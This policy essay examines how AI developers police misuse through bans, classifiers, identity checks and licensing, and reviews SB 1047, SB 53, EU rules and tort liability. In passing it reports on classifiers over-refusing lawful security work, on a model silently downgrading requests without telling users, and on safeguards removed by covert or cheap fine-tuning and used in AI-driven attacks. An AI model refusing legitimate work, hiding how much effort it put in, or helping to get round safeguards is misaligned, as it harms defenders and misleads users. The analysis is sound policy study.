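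OpenAI publishes less. Its transparency page counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals. It also files a yearly report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, with counts for EU users in separate data files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the files count warnings as suspensions and count two actions over one piece of content separately. These counts therefore don't measure the same things as Anthropic's.

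An OpenAI user can appeal by email or through the support service. Under its policy, the company "may" notify users of its reasons. It also warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices, can lead to further action. That warning is reasonable for people who flood the service with complaints, but it could also discourage a user who doesn't know why OpenAI closed the account and so can't tell how strong their case is.

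### Lawful work that looks like an attack

Lawful users face refusals as well as bans, because classifiers also block individual requests. Anthropic has published figures for its "constitutional classifiers," which it developed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The version described in early 2025 raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A redesigned version, described in January 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to computing. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on running its models, the improvement would cut the cost of screening from about $2.4 billion to $100 million.

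The 0.05% rate is an average, and the refusals don't fall evenly on all users. If 1% of a model's traffic concerned computer security, and a hacking classifier with the same average rate made all its mistakes there, it would wrongly refuse 5% of security requests. A novelist might never see a refusal, while a penetration tester who sent 200 requests a day would get about ten.

A hacking classifier could easily do worse than the one for weapons. Few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a developer can block the whole subject without obstructing much legitimate work. But thousands of companies pay people to test their security by breaking into their systems, and blocking all help with hacking would obstruct that work.

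Some users say they have lost their accounts over such work. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one user reported being banned for "Cyber Abuse" while using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said a bot rejected their appeal within ten minutes. Another reported two failed appeals, though others in the thread had apparently got their accounts back. Elsewhere on the forum, a banned user complained that they could not log in and export their data, which Anthropic allows users banned under its usage policy to do.

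Nobody outside OpenAI can check these stories, and a banned attacker would have a reason to write the same post. But OpenAI does sometimes suspend the wrong people. On June 5, 2026, it restored access to "incorrectly suspended users," according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The incident lasted less than three hours, and the notice does not say how many users were suspended or why, so the suspensions may have been unrelated to hacking.

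Users know when a model refuses a request, but they may not notice when it downgrades one. Anthropic drew a backlash in June 2026 because it had not been telling users of its Fable 5 model when it downgraded their requests over national security concerns. It then agreed to tell them about both downgrades and rejections, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Developers have a reason not to tell users, since attackers then can't easily learn where the limits are. But a defender who isn't told may conclude that a network is safe when the model has only made a weak attempt at testing it.

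The lawful work can be very valuable for its price. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account, describes a month in which staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the systems of nine government organizations. Using the models cost £13,000, about £1,400 per organization. The models followed weaknesses from one service into another, which traditional scanning software can't do. One critical flaw in the code behind an important public service would have let an outsider set off automated processes by posting a comment. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

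If a classifier had blocked that project, the flaws would have stayed in place until somebody else found them, and nobody would have counted the loss. Finding the flaws benefits third parties, so that benefit belongs in b in the earlier two-threshold formula, but the developer would have lost only its share of £13,000.

### A safe harbor for independent researchers

Researchers who test the AI models themselves have a similar problem. To test a safeguard, they have to try to get past it, and repeated attempts make their accounts look like attackers' accounts. Researchers who depend on their accounts may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

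In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers give these researchers a safe harbor. Unlike the copyright safe harbor, which protects companies, this one would protect the researchers. Developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Hundreds of researchers and other supporters signed an open letter calling for these commitments.

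The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep, because software may close an account before anyone asks what it was for. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Developers could also allow an independent review of suspensions. Vouching works well for professors but badly for talented amateurs, who find many security flaws. Both groups could use an independent review, but they would lose access while it goes on.

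Even if an attacker posed as a researcher, the safe harbor could exclude most of what the attacker wanted to do. Researchers can test a model's safeguards on systems they own or on invented targets. A developer could protect that work and still ban anyone who broke into a third party's network. The proposal would do less for penetration testers, who work on other people's networks with permission that the developer can't see.

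### Checking who the user is

Identity checks are meant to supply the missing information. OpenAI runs them for high-risk cybersecurity work under the name Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defenders. Such checks are sensible because a request to test a login page is much less alarming from a known employee of a security company than from an anonymous account opened yesterday.

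Identity checks also make it possible to hold someone responsible. If a verified user attacks a hospital, the developer has a name to give the police, and a banned user can't return as easily under the same identity. But verification doesn't show whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. The group that used Claude Code might have failed a check on its imaginary security company, but a government with time and money could set up a real one.

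Developers must collect sensitive data to run these programs. When OpenAI introduced verification for organizations in 2025, it asked for a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organization every 90 days. A program for security professionals may also need details of the applicant's employer and work. Together with the account's history, this data would link a real name to the weaknesses that person had looked for, and perhaps found, in their clients' networks, so the records would be worth stealing.

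Some honest people can't pass identity checks or won't try. They include people without an accepted document, people who work under a pseudonym because they investigate criminals or governments, and researchers in unsupported countries, where hospitals need to find their security weaknesses as much as hospitals in California do. Students and self-taught hobbyists may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer loses little revenue by turning such people away, so it may do so, much as banks do with small money transmitters.

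### Checks by cloud companies

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require know-your-customer checks at companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. The reasoning, Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, is that developers have to go through these companies, as money launderers have to go through banks. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with people who train powerful models, whereas a hacker usually needs only to use a model that somebody else has trained.

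An identifiable customer has to commit to a long computing job to train a large model, so a cloud company has few customers to check and plenty of time to check them. Requests to a finished model are small and extremely numerous, and software generates many of them. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how the checks would work for these requests. Monitoring each one would also intrude more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run.

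Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would extend the checks to buyers of chips and verify the chips' location after the sale, so that a global pause on dangerous training could be enforced. A hacker who needs a few rented servers would fall far below the thresholds they have in mind.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that came closer to covering hackers. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers by collecting information including names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would have had to answer some questions too, because companies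 would have needed to ask everyone to find out who was foreign.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 at the end of his first term. That order remained in place, so the revocation did not settle whether cloud companies should check their customers.

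A rule like this could identify some attackers that checks by AI developers would miss, because someone who uses an open-weight model never deals with its developer but may rent a server from a cloud company to run it. The rule would not reach attackers who run models on their own machines or rent from foreign cloud companies outside the rule. Cloud companies would also learn little about what a customer was doing unless they inspected the rented server, which most business customers would refuse.

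Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of trained models and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. That finding applies when a cooperative company runs the model and the user has low or medium ability. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with high technical capability that ran the model itself.

### Where blocked attackers go

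Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must prevent misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers is hard to meet here. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks," programs originally made for security testing that direct a model through an attack step by step.

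Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers are a more direct failure of gatekeeping than the open models because they sell access to hosted models that the attackers could not or would not buy openly. An identity check does little if a verified customer, or someone who has stolen that customer's account, resells access to many other people.

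Johnson also reports an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the system had found and exploited a weakness in the organization's database software. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate more and more decisions to AI in this way. Loui said the older open models many of them use have safeguards that are easy to overcome.

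Open models can be only a short time behind hosted ones. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation cited by Lawfare, a national security publication, found that Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. An attacker shut out of Opus in January could therefore have continued much, but not all, of the work with Kimi.

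Developers can't tell from their own data how many attackers move to other models. Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies to avoid its monitoring. When a banned user stops appearing in the data, the ban looks successful whether the person gave up or moved. A better test would use investigations of attacks on victims, in which investigators could record which model the attacker used, if they can discover it, and whether the attacker had switched after a ban.

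The NCSC's findings also suggest that potential victims can do more than AI developers to stop these attacks. The agency saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and said that good security practice, such as installing software fixes and controlling who can reach what inside a network, could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

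This weakens the case for imposing heavy burdens on lawful AI users. If a hospital can close a known hole by updating its software, blocking thousands of penetration testers to keep attackers away from that hole is hard to justify. But many organizations have neglected such updates for years, and a small clinic with one overworked technician may not adopt better practices this month, even if they could prevent an attack. Until it does, making attacks slower or more expensive still protects it.

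### What a delay could be worth

Bans and refusals may still be useful even though attacks rose. Without them, attackers could have used the strongest hosted models freely, and attacks might have been more frequent or worse. The NCSC saw no new weaknesses among the incidents it reviewed, and Kimi lagged behind the hosted models at finding new weaknesses. Safeguards on hosted models may be part of the reason that attackers were still using old weaknesses.

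That advantage matters more as the best models improve. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which the institute had not planted any flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the agency's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet and apply patches within hours. An organization used to patching monthly would need time to learn to patch that quickly.

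A delay can be valuable even if every blocked attacker eventually finds another model. Suppose unrestricted access to a new hosted model would let criminals do an extra $100 million of damage a month, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months. If safeguards stop half of the damage while the rest continues through resold accounts, they prevent $50 million a month, or $300 million before the open model arrives. If defenders use the six months to fix the weaknesses the new model can find, the delay also prevents damage after that.

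Now suppose the same safeguards block so many defenders that weaknesses go unfixed and cause $60 million of damage a month. The safeguards then do $10 million more harm than good each month. Defenders are also no better prepared when the open model appears, so the delay is worth having only if they can work during it.

Defenders may already be at a disadvantage. David Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can accept some failures when a model tries things, but a hospital can't let one experiment with the systems that keep patients alive. Software companies issued patches at record rates over the summer, but a patch protects only the customers who install it.

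Vetted access is the most promising way to benefit from delay, because it gives defenders the strong model first. It works best when the developer admits defenders quickly and includes the people who maintain widely used software. One fix by a maintainer can protect millions of users, including the hobbyists and foreign hospitals that the program leaves out. A slow program that admits only large companies would use up the same six months, and small organizations would still be waiting for patches when the open model arrived.

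## Responsibility for licensees and modified open models

A developer can ban its own users, but many people reach a model through somebody else. A business may build a product on it, another company may train it further, and a stranger may download a copy. The developer has less control in each successive case, and lawmakers have to decide how far its responsibility should extend.

### What the developer can know, forbid and stop

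Suppose a company sells a homework helper that runs on a hosted model, and one of its 200,000 pupils asks for help writing a computer virus. The model can refuse, and the developer's contract with the company can forbid such requests. But the request comes from the company's account, so the developer can't ban the pupil without cutting off the company and all its other pupils.

The developer has little reason to cut off the whole company. With the $10 million penalty from the earlier two-threshold example, the developer would keep a company that pays $1 million a year until the chance of harm passed 10%, compared with 0.0024% for a single subscriber. This leniency may also be better for society. If each pupil gets $100 of value a year from the product, cutting them all off destroys $20 million of value to prevent a $10 million harm. It would be much better for the company to ban only the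 pupil responsible, which it can do if it attaches a random code for each user to its requests and the developer reports that pupil's code back.

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model must send the developer its training examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that many developers say they monitor what such customers do, limit fine-tuning and forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. These controls can fail. One research team covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so a company may not know it has made its copy less safe.

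The developer of an open-weight model must rely on public information to detect misuse. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, suggests that developers watch forums and social media for it.

| Who has the model | What the developer can know | What it can forbid | What it can stop |
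|---|---|---|---|
| Business using a hosted model | The requests, but usually not who sent them | Harmful use by the business and its users | A single request, or the whole business |
| Company fine-tuning a hosted model | The training examples and later requests | Harmful training data and removal of safeguards | The fine-tuned copy |
| Company holding the weights under contract | What the company reports | The same, and passing the weights on | Updates and support, or the copy itself if a court agrees |
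| Stranger who downloads the weights | What becomes public | Whatever the license bans | Copies on hosting sites that cooperate |

### SB 1047 and the modifier's threshold

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which assigned responsibility along this chain. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It applied only to "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Ordinary fraud and hacking fell far below that level.

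A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million. At that price, a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have passed the dollar threshold but not the computing threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified model.

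The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove the refusals, which is the modification that most worries people. The drafters probably meant to include such copies. The gap might not have mattered much, because the developer's tests also had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

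Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. A terrorist's use of the model would not by itself have proved a violation.

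The developer also had to be able to shut down the model and its derivatives, but only those it controlled. A developer that had published the weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine would have been at most $10 million, or 2% of the damage from the smallest cyberattack the bill covered. That fine alone would have given a developer too little reason to be careful, but the attorney general could also seek damages.

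Developers could not use their contracts to make customers take on this liability in exchange for access. That protected small businesses, which usually have to accept the developer's terms, but it also removed one way to make a careless licensee pay.

### Objections, replies and the veto

Developers of open models objected that they could not control how strangers used their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, comparing a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it. They also argued that developers could not control what users do with open models without seriously harming users' privacy.

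The comparison fits ordinary crimes better than the ones in the bill. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would have been responsible only for what its model added. But the organizations were right that testing would be hard, because a developer would have had to predict what people could do with modified copies, including copies made with techniques that did not exist when it ran the tests.

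Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted in a letter that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Smaller companies have access to many advanced models only because larger ones release them. Lofgren also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the same fear about Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models.

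Wiener's reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), said that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The text of the bill supports this. Wiener also said that the bill did not apply to startups, since it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train or that someone had overhauled at significant expense.

That reply doesn't answer Lofgren's main objection. A startup with no duties under the bill could still lose access to a free model if Meta decided that releasing it was too risky. Wiener responded to the liability argument in an interview with Lawfare, saying that people can already sue developers under existing law. That fairly answers the claim that the bill created liability from nothing, but a public enforcer able to seek large fines would still have added to developers' risk.

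The legislature changed the bill after these letters. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments on August 19 and 22. The open-model organizations had criticized a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The final bill instead required "reasonable care," the familiar standard in negligence cases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection in the veto message, Newsom (2024), was that the bill regulated models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The message does not mention open models or liability for modified copies.

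The criticism of size is especially strong for modified models. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of the techniques improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, could therefore match a model above the threshold on some tasks after a cheap modification.

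### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favored transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

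SB 53's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

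SB 53 does not make a developer liable for other people's misuse of its model or a modified copy. The law affects downstream misuse indirectly, partly by requiring the developer to follow its own plan. If the plan promises to screen fine-tuning data for material on biological weapons and the company stops doing so, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that never made the promise would not face that penalty, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

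The other way is incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such an incident could be a mass poisoning that somebody planned with expert-level help from the model. The developer of a hosted model might find the conversations in its records, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that its model was involved.

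SB 53 is more lenient than SB 1047 would have been toward companies that modify other people's models. To count as a frontier developer, a company apparently has to use more than 10^26 operations itself, over three times the number at which SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible. SB 53 does not give the original developer a duty of care over modified copies to make up for this.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a revenue test replaced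 the earlier way of deciding which developers count as large. The agreed threshold was $500 million, as in California, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

These duties also concern what a developer discloses about its own conduct, and do not make it liable for its users' crimes. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which analyzes an earlier version of the Act, adds that it does not regulate ordinary users or companies that deploy AI as a separate class. New York could still become stricter than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules.

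Illinois has since passed a similar law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Congress may replace them. A House draft from June 2026 would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. Depending on its wording, that duty could bring back the question SB 1047 tried to settle of how much care a developer owes over copies it no longer controls.

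### The European rule for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. As Williams and colleagues note, the Act recognizes that people can modify or fine-tune such models "into new models," which implies that a modifier can become a provider. Under a rule of thumb in guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then generally cover only its own changes.

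For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the European threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to the 3 × 10^25 in SB 1047. The European threshold rises for larger models, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same until a state agency changed it. If the original model took 10^27 operations, someone modifying it would need to use more than 3.3 × 10^26 to become a provider under the European rule.

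Both thresholds are sensible for deciding who has built what amounts to a new model, but they are poor at identifying dangerous modifications. Someone who removes a model's refusals using 1% of the original computation reaches about a thirtieth of either threshold. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects the rules to cover very few modifiers. In most cases, then, the original provider is the only company with duties, such as testing the most capable models and giving documentation to businesses that build on them.

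### What Williams and colleagues would do first

Williams and colleagues considered whether governments should regulate modifiers directly. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, by fine-tuning it or building software around it that changes what it can do. This group is very large. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year.

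Regulating modifiers directly would let an agency act against someone who had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer. But the agency would have to watch thousands of companies and individuals, many of whom could not afford to comply or would expect never to be caught. Some would also lack the access they need to test their changes properly.

Regulating only the original developers keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. But a developer cannot foresee every modification, and one that fears punishment may forbid modification altogether or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring for misuse. If a law barred only original developers from training on certain dangerous data, a developer could also evade it by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

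Williams and colleagues therefore recommend acting in stages:

1. Governments issue voluntary guidance for both groups. Original developers would explain which modifications are risky, for example, and modifiers would report incidents and update a model's documentation.
2. When governments regulate original developers, they require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible.
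3. Governments monitor harm from modified models and regulate some modifiers directly if the first two measures prove insufficient.

The third stage would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already covers. They would have to register with the authorities if they knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that their changes could create an unacceptable risk. They would then also have to show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

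This test is much better targeted than a computing threshold because it would cover the $50,000 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. Criminals would not register, but the rule would be most useful against businesses that openly sell or host models without safeguards, since an agency could find them and act before anyone proved a particular crime.

The order of the stages depends on how urgent the problem is. In 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce," partly because it is hard to show that the modification caused the harm. This scarcity is a good reason to start with guidance and monitoring. The attacks with open models in late 2026 strengthen the case for moving faster, to the extent that the attackers had modified those models.

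### Licenses that ban harmful uses

A developer that releases weights can still attach a license. Meta's licenses allow most people to use and modify its Llama models for free, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out need separate permission. An accompanying policy bans uses such as terrorism, fraud, writing malware and military work.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military institute, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorized and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back, and suing the researchers would probably have achieved nothing. A few days later, Meta said it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, so a license's limits can also depend on who the user is.

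Meta had already tried to enforce its rights after the first Llama model leaked in March 2023. It had given the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice over a tool for downloading the leaked weights, but the weights kept circulating.

Partnership on AI explains why such licenses are hard to enforce. Usually only the rights owner or its agent can sue, and somebody has to pay for the case. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the developer has to rely on contract law, and the license may not bind a person who got a copy from someone else and never accepted the terms.

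Strict terms can backfire because they conflict with the usual open-source principle that anyone may use software for any purpose. Partnership on AI warns that users may therefore switch to models with fewer restrictions, leaving the safest models with less use and investment. The terms do very little to stop determined criminals, but they give honest companies a clear rule and give hosting sites a basis for removing a modified model that somebody advertises for a banned purpose.

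### Small developers and the companies that host models

Rules that look modest can still burden small companies that modify models. For example, if registering and testing a modified model cost $200,000, a company that spent $20 million on the modification would pay 1% more. A startup that spent $50,000 would pay four times as much for compliance as for the modification itself, so it would probably give up the project or ignore the law.

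Exempting small modifiers solves only part of the problem, because many of them depend on weights that a larger company gives away. That company earns little directly from each download, so under the two-threshold formula even a small expected penalty could outweigh its reasons to release the weights. If it withholds them, the exempt modifiers lose more than a safety test would have cost them.

There is limited evidence that liability for users' crimes would lead developers to withhold open models. Lofgren cited Meta's 2024 decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. This shows that a developer may withhold an open model over regulation, but Meta's decision did not involve liability for users' crimes. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can measure its impact on open releases.

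Businesses that lose an open model would have to rent a hosted one. Its owner could raise the price, forbid modifications, read their requests or close their accounts. Closing accounts is similar to what Lofgren feared from a shutdown duty. An owner held responsible for misuse would have more reason to use these powers, and customers would have fewer alternatives.

### The gap that an exemption leaves

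Exempting open models would avoid these burdens, but it would make policing hosted models less effective. The more blocked criminals switch to an open model, the less harm the policing prevents, while lawful users of hosted models are still monitored and mistakenly banned as much as before.

An exemption for open models can also reward companies for giving up control, since a company that must monitor a model it hosts would have no duties over one it gives away. Few companies would abandon a profitable service for that reason alone, but one that already planned to release its weights would have less reason to test them thoroughly or to start with a limited release.

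SB 1047 treated modified open models reasonably. It dropped the shutdown duty for copies the developer no longer controlled, because nobody could comply with it, but kept the duty to take care before release. A developer of an open model can meet that duty by fine-tuning its own model to be as harmful as possible, as Partnership on AI suggests, and testing what the result can do. If the modified copy gives real help with a biological weapon, the developer should not publish the weights, even if the original model reliably refuses such requests. For everyday fraud, the benefits of open release could easily outweigh the extra harm.

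Even a good rule of this kind would leave much of the gap open. Wiener said that SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The bill would not have covered a foreign company that published its weights without doing business there. If American developers stopped releasing models while foreign ones continued, criminals would lose little, and American startups would depend on foreign models or hosted services.

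Companies that host open models are easier for American law to reach. According to Partnership on AI, a service that runs an open model for its customers can monitor requests much as the developer of a hosted model does. A site that only offers downloads cannot see how people use a model afterward, but it can remove a version built to make intimate images of real people. Removal works better against the registered user who uploaded the model than against people who have already downloaded it, because downloaders can keep using their copies or share them elsewhere. The site therefore has to act quickly to prevent much harm.

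## Suing developers for crimes committed by users

Victims can sue the criminal, but a mass shooter is often dead, and a hacker may be abroad or have no money, so victims also sue companies that supplied something the criminal used. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Such suits need no new statute. Courts apply rules that judges developed for landlords, gun makers and publishers to decide, after the harm, whether the developer should have prevented it.

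### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. It gives the example of a developer that releases a powerful model without checking how people could misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to write a destructive computer worm they could not have written alone. Existing law could plausibly make the developer pay for the damage.

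A developer that fails to warn the police about a user may not be liable, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else. Courts make exceptions for special relationships. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Users confide in chatbots too, but the developer has not examined them and may not know their real names. A court could therefore reject a claim against the developer for failing to warn and still allow a claim that the model itself was unsafe.

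The user's decision to commit the crime is another obstacle. Courts increasingly hold that a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned publicly about serious misuse, so they would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun makers even when the shootings were foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI developers as they have about gun makers.

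Causation may be even harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A plaintiff also usually has to show that reasonable care would *probably* have prevented the injury. Suppose warning the police would have had a 30% chance of preventing each of ten attacks. Warnings would have prevented three attacks on average, but the developer would owe nothing, because no victim could show that a warning would probably have prevented theirs. If the chance were 60%, the developer could owe damages for all ten.

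### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable if a defect in its product injured someone. A chatbot's design might be defective if a practical, safer design would have prevented the injury at a reasonable cost. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Lawyers often call product liability strict, meaning that it doesn't require fault, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict rules and rules that resemble negligence.

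The plaintiff in a product liability suit first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In 2024, courts most often held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a companion app in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's suicide, but not over the ideas expressed in the app's conversations. The ruling was preliminary, and the case concerned the death of a user, not a crime committed by one.

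The plaintiff must then identify the better design. A filter that would have blocked a killer's questions might also have blocked similar questions from a crime writer, and a court that weighs the filter's benefits against its drawbacks should count the writer's loss.

### Aiding and abetting after Twitter v. Taamneh

A person who helps somebody commit a wrong can share liability for it. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much help is enough to make someone liable. A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American antiterrorism law. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' software recommended the group's posts to people likely to be interested.

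The Court required that somebody had committed a wrongful act, that the defendant had been generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that the defendant had knowingly given substantial help with the wrong itself. Its model was an older case about a burglar's partner who had kept his accounts and handled the money from stolen goods for years. She was liable when he killed a homeowner, even though she had not known about the killing in advance.

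All nine justices ruled for the companies. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and the family did not allege that the attackers had used the platforms to plan the shooting. Liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and failing to remove terrorists did not meet that standard. In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning to gun makers that allegedly knew some dealers were supplying Mexican cartels, and the Cox decision on internet piracy followed in 2026.

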